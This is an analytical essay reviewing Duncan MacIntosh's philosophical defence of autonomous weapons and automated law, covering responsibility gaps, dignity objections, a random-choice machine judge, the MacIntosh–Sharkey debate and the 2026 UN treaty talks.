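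This explains much of what is wrong with ordinary mines, but it is in tension with his worry about hacking. The radio link that lets an owner switch a weapon off could also let an enemy hack it. A timer would avoid that risk, but it can't respond to an early ceasefire. Leveringhaus asks how anyone would regain control of an autonomous submarine in the open sea, and warns that such a weapon could remain much more ready for combat than an old mine.

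### Sparing the killer and choosing targets better

MacIntosh argues that a machine should sometimes kill in a person's place because the person would suffer from doing it. A soldier who must kill a few people to save many might become suicidal, or might become callous and do wrong more easily later. He compares handing the task to a machine with how commanders already leave detailed decisions about killing to their subordinates, partly to avoid moral exhaustion. Unlike subordinates, the machine can't be harmed by the decisions.

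He extends this to a robotic firing squad, in which several operators each launch a drone at the same target. If they could watch and recall their drones, each might recall his on finding that it was likely to be the fatal one, until either nobody killed the target or one person did and bore the guilt alone. It may therefore be better for the operators not to know whose drone is likely to kill.

Soldiers can suffer psychological harm even when they fight from a distance. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, reports research that found similar rates of post-traumatic stress disorder in drone pilots and pilots in the cockpit. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) includes the argument that autonomous weapons could spare young soldiers psychological harm and guilt.

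Heyns thinks somebody ought to bear this burden. He suggests that leaders who had personally made the central decisions of the world wars founded the United Nations partly because they had felt the burden of those decisions. MacIntosh can reply that he means only morally required killings, but a society in which nobody feels the burden of killing may become worse at identifying them.

MacIntosh's remaining reasons are precision and speed. He describes a weapon that defends an aircraft carrier by shooting down whatever appears on its radar, starting with large, fast, close objects that don't identify themselves as civilian. Waiting for approval or a veto would slow the weapon and, he thinks, make the results morally worse. The example is strong because few objects have a legitimate reason to be in the sky above a warship.

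His other example is weaker. He imagines a weapon that uses metal detectors to find out who is armed "and is therefore a genuine threat". But a hunter or a police officer may carry a gun, as Heyns notes, and a civilian may be carrying a large piece of metal. The weapon could not determine which of these people it may attack just by detecting metal more accurately.

### Is it worse to be killed by a machine?

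A short version of the dignity objection appears in The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support*. If it is wrong to treat people as mere means, it seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, develop the idea into an argument that would apply even to a weapon that never picked a wrong target:

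1. Killing someone normally violates a right. Soldiers on opposing sides may kill each other because each gives up the right not to be a target for the other.
2. They give it up only to agents who can understand the value of a life and judge whether to use the permission.
3. A machine cannot understand this, because it has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality. So it cannot hold the permission.
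4. A soldier who holds the permission cannot pass it on to something incapable of holding it. An executive, similarly, can't hand his authority in a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter.
5. Whoever sends the machine therefore wrongs the soldiers it targets.

A gun raises no such problem, they say, because the soldier who fires it chooses the target.

MacIntosh's general answer is that an act can be bad in itself and still be right. Pain is bad, but you should grab a hot doorknob if that is the only way out of a burning building. This conflicts with Heyns's view that if it is wrong for machines to decide whom to kill, no benefit can justify it. It doesn't refute Skerker and colleagues, who leave open whether the wrong they describe outweighs the good autonomous weapons might do.

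MacIntosh then offers four cases. In the first, the armed group ISIL is about to overrun your village and an automatic sentry gun is your only defence. Surely you should turn it on. This is a good case against an absolute ban, but it doesn't show that nothing is wrong with death by machine. It is also a poor test of the argument about permissions, which concerns soldiers who follow the laws of war for reasonably just states, not attackers like these.

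In the second case, you face capture and beheading, and can have a robot kill you quickly instead. You might well prefer the robot, and MacIntosh gives a good reason. A human killer could take pity on you but doesn't, whereas a machine has no contempt for you and there is no point in pleading with it. So death by machine is not always more humiliating than death at human hands. But unlike the soldiers in the objection, you have chosen the machine here.

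His third and fourth cases appeal to the dignity of people other than the one killed. A murder victim's dignity might require the killer's death when only a robot can reach the killer, or having to kill a monstrous criminal might degrade a decent executioner. Even if we accept both claims, they concern targets who have done something terrible, so they don't explain why a machine may kill an ordinary soldier who is merely on the other side.

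MacIntosh also asks why harm from a machine should be worse than help from one. If you were dying of thirst in the desert, you would drink water that a supply drone dropped, without feeling insulted that a machine had picked you out. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks being chosen by a machine is degrading in itself. But harming and helping still differ, because a stranger needs special permission to shoot you but not to leave you water.

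None of these examples answers the argument about permissions. Leveringhaus has a better reply. He argues that the person who programs a weapon to attack enemy soldiers has already decided to kill them. The machine determines only which of them dies, and in war that is often a matter of luck. When an artillery operator fires a mortar at enemy positions, nobody may know why one soldier died and another didn't. Skerker and colleagues could answer that the mortar shell does not select anyone. But it isn't obvious that a soldier is wronged if a machine selects him but not if chance does.

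### Good users, bad outcomes

MacIntosh's argument depends heavily on an assumption about the user. He says that in several of his cases a readiness to reconsider would lower moral expected utility "by hypothesis". If so, a user who maximizes moral expected utility clearly should not reconsider. But it is uncertain how often real users are in that position, and whether they can tell. Someone who has misjudged a target may also have misjudged whether she will need to think again.

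The assumption also limits what the cases can show about policy. They count against O'Connell's claim that a person should always make the final decision, but a law must also cover careless and malicious users. In an earlier draft, *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation* (2014), MacIntosh predicted that "the most responsible users" would have the weapons first, but even if they did, they could still make mistakes.

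In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity. As Skerker and colleagues set out his argument, it would be unjust to blame the programmer or the commander for what the machine chose to do, and pointless to blame the machine. On this argument, nobody may use such weapons, because waging war is permissible only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths.

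MacIntosh answers this mostly in a note, where he treats the weapon like a subordinate. A commander is to blame if she delegates to a person she knows is likely to commit an atrocity, or to a machine she knows is highly unpredictable. She may take the risk if it is very small compared with the moral gain. Leveringhaus likewise holds that people who launch a weapon knowing it may behave unexpectedly are responsible for imposing that risk on others. He adds that states can pay for wrongful harm, as the United States did after one of its soldiers, Robert Bales, murdered Afghan civilians.

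This deals with recklessness, but not with a careful commander whose weapon kills the wrong people anyway. On MacIntosh's view, she did nothing wrong. Such gaps in responsibility already exist. Horowitz recalls that an American Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003, and that nobody was held personally accountable. But autonomous weapons could make them more common. Heyns suggests assigning responsibility before a weapon is used and recording every attack. Recording attacks would make it harder to keep the members of MacIntosh's robotic firing squad from learning who killed the target.

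MacIntosh's case for precision depends on how well the weapons perform. Heyns proposes comparing them with people in the same situation, since people also make many mistakes. Battlefield records do not always allow this comparison. Heller (2023) notes, for example, that it was unclear whether two drones in use in Ukraine, the Lancet and the Punisher, had ever operated fully autonomously, because a person normally supervised them. Leveringhaus thought in 2022 that machines could reliably tell people from objects but not combatants from civilians, and he expected armies to use autonomous weapons against tanks, submarines and radar stations. AI has improved a great deal since, so his assessment may no longer hold.

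A weapon can hit exactly what it aims at and still do great harm, so a high hit rate would not be enough to prove MacIntosh right. Israel's Harpy, a missile that circles until it detects a certain type of radar, is one of the few existing weapons that Horowitz thinks may already count as fully autonomous. He points out that it will destroy the radar whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school.

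## Would MacIntosh automate the law, and does he oppose a ban on autonomous weapons?

MacIntosh (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* that anyone who values the rule of law should want machines to write, administer and enforce as much of the law as possible, including the law of war.

### Why machines should apply the law

Under the rule of law, everyone is supposed to live by the same principles. But the people who apply those principles have biases, get tired, give in to impulse and can't work out everything the principles imply. MacIntosh thinks we could build machines without these failings. Fallible people would still design the machines, but the designers could take their time, without the pressure of a real case, and let colleagues, overseers and interest groups check the work for bias.

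MacIntosh thinks automating the law is a smaller task than it looks, because legal work is already divided. Legislators make laws, police arrest people who seem to have broken them, and judges decide guilt and sentence. No one person has to do all of these jobs well, so no single machine does either. A machine that replaces a judge only has to do the job at least as well as human judges do. We don't abolish the courts when they make an occasional mistake, and MacIntosh wouldn't hold machines to a higher standard. He adds that many officials already work like machines. He sees someone who scores refugees against a checklist as a very slow cog in a device that policymakers designed.

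In 2016, MacIntosh thought the skills people share with animals, such as recognizing objects, would be the hardest to automate. Applying rules to a description of the facts would be easier, so he expected an automated general to be easier to build than an automated soldier. He imagines a program called "WebGeneral" that asks platoon leaders about the risk to soldiers and civilians and the target's importance, then authorizes or refuses the mission. But the platoon leaders may be as biased and tired as any judge, and much of the moral judgment goes into deciding how important a target is.

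MacIntosh proposes that if nobody can write down the rules of morality, a machine could learn by copying people's moral reactions. This undercuts his reason for wanting moral machines, because the machine may copy people's biases too. A biased program could also affect every case in the country, not only those in one judge's courtroom.

### A judge that flips a coin

MacIntosh worries that his proposal may rest on a false idea of what law is. On what he calls the rote conception, law consists of unambiguous rules that officials apply literally and without exception. On the deliberation conception, it is a continuing argument about what ambiguous rules mean and whether they cover a given case. Rote law looks easier to automate, though machines could handle parking fines and most tax returns on either conception. But even rote law isn't fully mechanical, because people sometimes ought to break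 a law, and often no other law specifies when. MacIntosh thinks a machine that always obeyed would not understand what law is.

Even so, he thinks people greatly overestimate how hard it would be to automate a judge. Suppose an interviewer rates an offender's remorse from one to ten, and a machine gives lighter sentences for higher scores. Morality leaves a lot of latitude in sentencing, so we might find we could live with the results, even though the method sounds crude.

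He also imagines a judge for ambiguous rules, which works like this:

1. The parties to a case propose different interpretations of the law.
2. The machine picks one at random.
3. It searches earlier cases for statements that entail the verdict this interpretation calls for.
4. If it finds them, it sets them out as an argument and gives the verdict. If it doesn't, it tries another interpretation.

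Often the machine could have defended a different verdict just as well. MacIntosh thinks the same is true of human judges, since past cases usually support several readings and arguably none is uniquely right. If we didn't know about the coin flip, we might find the verdict plausible. He concludes that machines can produce good enough law, partly because "good enough is all that law ever is".

But verdicts that look plausible one at a time can be arbitrary as a group. Suppose the machine decides 100 pairs of identical cases in which two readings are equally defensible, and it chooses between the readings at random. In about 50 of the pairs, it will convict one defendant and acquit the other, which is hard to reconcile with the impartiality MacIntosh started from. He could reply that human judges are inconsistent too. He could also have the machine treat its first ruling as binding, but then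 a random choice would settle the law for all later cases. A party could also improve its odds by submitting several readings that all favour it. And the machine's published argument isn't what led it to the verdict, so if a defendant refuted the argument, the machine would just produce another.

A machine doesn't have to choose at random. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experimenters varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court. Precedent strongly influenced the model and sympathy didn't, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. On the rote conception, the model did better than the judges. This is less clear on the deliberation conception, because sympathy may sometimes help a judge notice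 that a rule is producing the wrong result. The experiment used a single case and a model from 2024, so it is only a first test of whether automated judging would be good enough.

### Fit to rule but not to vote

A machine could do one legal job without being a full moral agent. But MacIntosh thinks it would have to be one before we could hold it accountable in place of its makers or users. He sets four conditions:

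- It can make choices because they are arguably the right ones.
- It can justify its choices and respond to objections.
- It can learn about morality from other agents and from its own experience.
- It is a moral patient, something whose interests others should take into account, because it has ends of its own.

He also says we should let a device choose its own behaviour only when it can do the right things for the right reasons, at least in the settings where we expect it to work. Taken strictly, this condition would rule out the automatic sentry gun he would use to defend a village, because the gun doesn't act for reasons. He could answer that the gun only carries out its owner's decision, but that answer is weaker for a weapon that judges for itself whether an attack would harm too many civilians.

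MacIntosh takes the idea of having ends from Immanuel Kant, who thought we should treat other people as having goals that matter, and not just use them for our own. In 2014, MacIntosh held that a moral agent must know firsthand what suffering is like. Two years later he suggested that it might be enough for a machine to be less likely to adopt a goal the more that goal would interfere with other people's goals. But neither the machine nor anyone else would mind if it failed to reach its goals. We would therefore have no duty to accommodate those goals, and the machine shouldn't have a vote, because voting is meant to add up what people care about. By the end of the article he doubts that it could be a full moral agent either.

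MacIntosh thinks an unfeeling machine might still be "fit to rule us". We could tell it our goals and ask which rules would give all of us the best chance of achieving them. But people's goals conflict, so the machine would need a way to decide whose goals take priority. MacIntosh hopes that a single moral theory will eventually settle such questions, and he thinks moral disagreement is already shrinking. His evidence is that modern states increasingly balance free markets with welfare. But that balance could just as well be a compromise between people who still disagree.

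Giving machines feelings would raise other problems. The machines would have claims on resources, and there could be enough of them to outvote us. It would also be wrong to create any whose lives were bound to be miserable. MacIntosh admits that these problems might cancel out the benefit of having impartial machines run the law.

### What MacIntosh says about a ban

In 2021, MacIntosh, Jai Galliott and Jens David Ohlin published *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a collection of essays that Oxford University Press presented as a corrective to a one-sided public view of "killer robots". Not all of it favours the weapons. In one chapter, *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) begins by defending them against Heather Roff, who had argued that planning to use them makes even a defensive war disproportionate, because the weapons would make peace harder to reach and start an arms race. Phillips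 replies, partly with MacIntosh's arguments, that states can still treat war as a last resort, and that every imbalance between armies causes resentment.

But Phillips doubts that a machine could have the authority to start a war. In just war theory, that decision belongs to a state or some other political community. If a country in peacetime deploys weapons that can begin hostilities without human involvement, it is unclear who is responsible for what they do. This objection doesn't apply to most of the cases in *Fire and Forget*, because in those a person has already decided to attack.

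In March 2018, MacIntosh debated Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group seeking a total ban on autonomous weapons. According to the University of King's College's *Noel Sharkey & Duncan MacIntosh square off*, Sharkey argued that soldiers who aren't sure whether someone is a civilian must assume that he is, and that an algorithm can't make this kind of judgment. He said nobody can hold a robot accountable, and he warned of software failures and cyberattacks. He expected the weapons to make war faster and more destructive, and he expected other countries to build cheap copies. He also didn't think robots would spare people from fighting, because the side whose robots lost would fight on.

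MacIntosh replied that armies should work out what each weapon can do and use it only on missions that suit it, such as patrolling a demilitarized zone, aerial combat or work in contaminated areas. He agreed that a machine would need to be much more intelligent if it might meet civilians, child soldiers or people trying to surrender. He thought well-chosen weapons could save the lives of soldiers and civilians, and said "don't use them" about weapons that would not. So the two men disagreed less about what machines could do in 2018 than about whether armies would respect the machines' limits.

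The college's account does not report MacIntosh rejecting a treaty, and he doesn't discuss one in his 2014 draft. But O'Connell, whom he criticizes in *Fire and Forget*, does propose a treaty. A total ban would forbid uses that MacIntosh thinks are permissible or even required, so his arguments count against a total ban, but not against a treaty that limits where and how armies use the weapons. Such a treaty would be one way to enforce the advice he gave in the debate.

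### Who would have the weapons

MacIntosh made his political case for autonomous weapons in the 2014 draft. In 2021, Phillips still cited a version of these arguments as unpublished, so they are best read as draft views.

One objection is that if some states develop the weapons, soon all of them will. MacIntosh expected the weapons to remain with functioning states for the foreseeable future, mostly Western states or states moving towards the West, which could use them to stop others from getting their own. He granted that terrorists might acquire a small drone that could fly a grenade into someone's bedroom. But only a huge industrial society can build a drone the size of a passenger liner, and he thought a society could grow that large only by being attractive to live in, and so roughly just.

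If the weapons did become as common as guns, he thought people would have to be nicer to each other. He said that the United States has five orders of magnitude fewer gun deaths each year than guns. With roughly 300 million guns and more than 30,000 deaths, the difference was closer to four orders of magnitude. Either figure shows only that most guns don't kill anyone in a given year.

He even suggested letting civilians have autonomous weapons so that they could kill their dictators, for instance with a drone that homes in on a ruler's phone. He thought democracies would have little to fear from this, since they can always replace a dead leader. This proposal conflicts with his hope that responsible states would keep the weapons from others.

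Gabriella Blum, a law professor, objected that autonomous weapons would make it too easy to go to war. They are cheap and portable, risk few of the attacker's own soldiers, and let a government act in relative secrecy. MacIntosh answered that careless wars come from failing to picture the consequences, weak policy and the lack of a free press, not from robots. He thought the dangers of having such weapons were easier to make up for than the lack of them. He also thought that war was sometimes too hard to start. A country might have a duty to stop atrocities in Africa but little national interest in doing so, and cheap weapons would make it more likely to act.

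These replies are fair but incomplete. Ease of use helps a government with good reasons as much as one with bad reasons, but a free press can't show people a war that is kept secret from it, so secrecy weakens the safeguard MacIntosh relies on.

Events have undermined his expectations about who would hold the weapons. In November 2014 he wrote that Russia and China had begun to align themselves with the West, drawn by trade. Russia had annexed Crimea that March, and in 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By 2018, Sharkey was naming Russia and China, along with the United States, as countries with aggressive programmes to develop autonomous weapons. In *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, Farge (2026) describes growing alarm about their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to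 more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts, but not yet on a large scale. MacIntosh was right that large industrial states would lead in developing the weapons. But Russia had the industry to develop them while it was invading its neighbour, so being able to build them is not good evidence that a society is just.

This matters because MacIntosh ends the draft by setting a condition on his defence of autonomous weapons. He imagines a machine that kills or imprisons unjust aggressors only if nothing else can stop them. It offers everyone else with a grievance whatever would settle it, such as a job, an apology, compensation or psychotherapy, and pays for this by taxing people who are unjustly rich or wouldn't miss the money. No such machine exists, so MacIntosh says we have to do its work ourselves. He "would take it all back",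 meaning the whole defence, if he didn't think most of the weapons' users would belong to a system like this, because he sees no other way for their use to be just.

Few countries come close to that standard, and some of those developing the weapons fall far short of it. The word "mostly" lets him reply that the more just states will still deploy the majority. But he can no longer assume that the condition holds, and if it doesn't, the defence in the draft fails by his own account.

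### The treaty talks

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draw up elements of a possible agreement. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by September 2026 more than 70 states supported the group's work as a basis for negotiations.

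That month the experts agreed to describe the weapons as any combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing death, without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari points out in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this description depends on what a system can do, and could extend to parts of a network that merely might help it find a target. On a literal reading, MacIntosh's aircraft-carrier defence would count even if its crew approved every shot. His point that a rule requiring a last-minute human decision would forbid bullets doesn't apply to this description, because a bullet can't identify or select anything.

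The convention's review conference met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules for the weapons. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one.

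*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a report in an advocacy group's newsletter, describes the overnight changes to the text. At about two in the morning on the last day, it still called on states to negotiate an agreement that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three the prohibitions and restrictions were gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". States agreed to elaborate an instrument by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. Farge reports that some observers now think states should consider a process outside the convention.

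MacIntosh's arguments count against some of the options that the delegates discussed and support others. His cases of justified use are reasons not to ban every autonomous weapon, and his preference for moral control over human control is a reason not to require a person to approve each attack. But his account of landmines supports requiring a way to switch the weapons off when the fighting stops, and what he said in 2018 supports keeping them away from civilians until they are much more intelligent. Some drafts would mainly have clarified existing law. That would fit his view that the weapons should follow the same principles as soldiers, but it would do little about governments that ignore those principles.

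In 2014, MacIntosh thought designing the weapons would be much easier than getting powerful states to act justly, because each of them favours its own people. The consensus rule makes this harder, since any one state can block an agreement that the rest would accept. An arms race can also resemble the prisoner's dilemma. On MacIntosh's theory of rational choice, states in such a race should come to prefer restraint towards others that also prefer it. This would require each state to know what the others had committed themselves to, but a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software.
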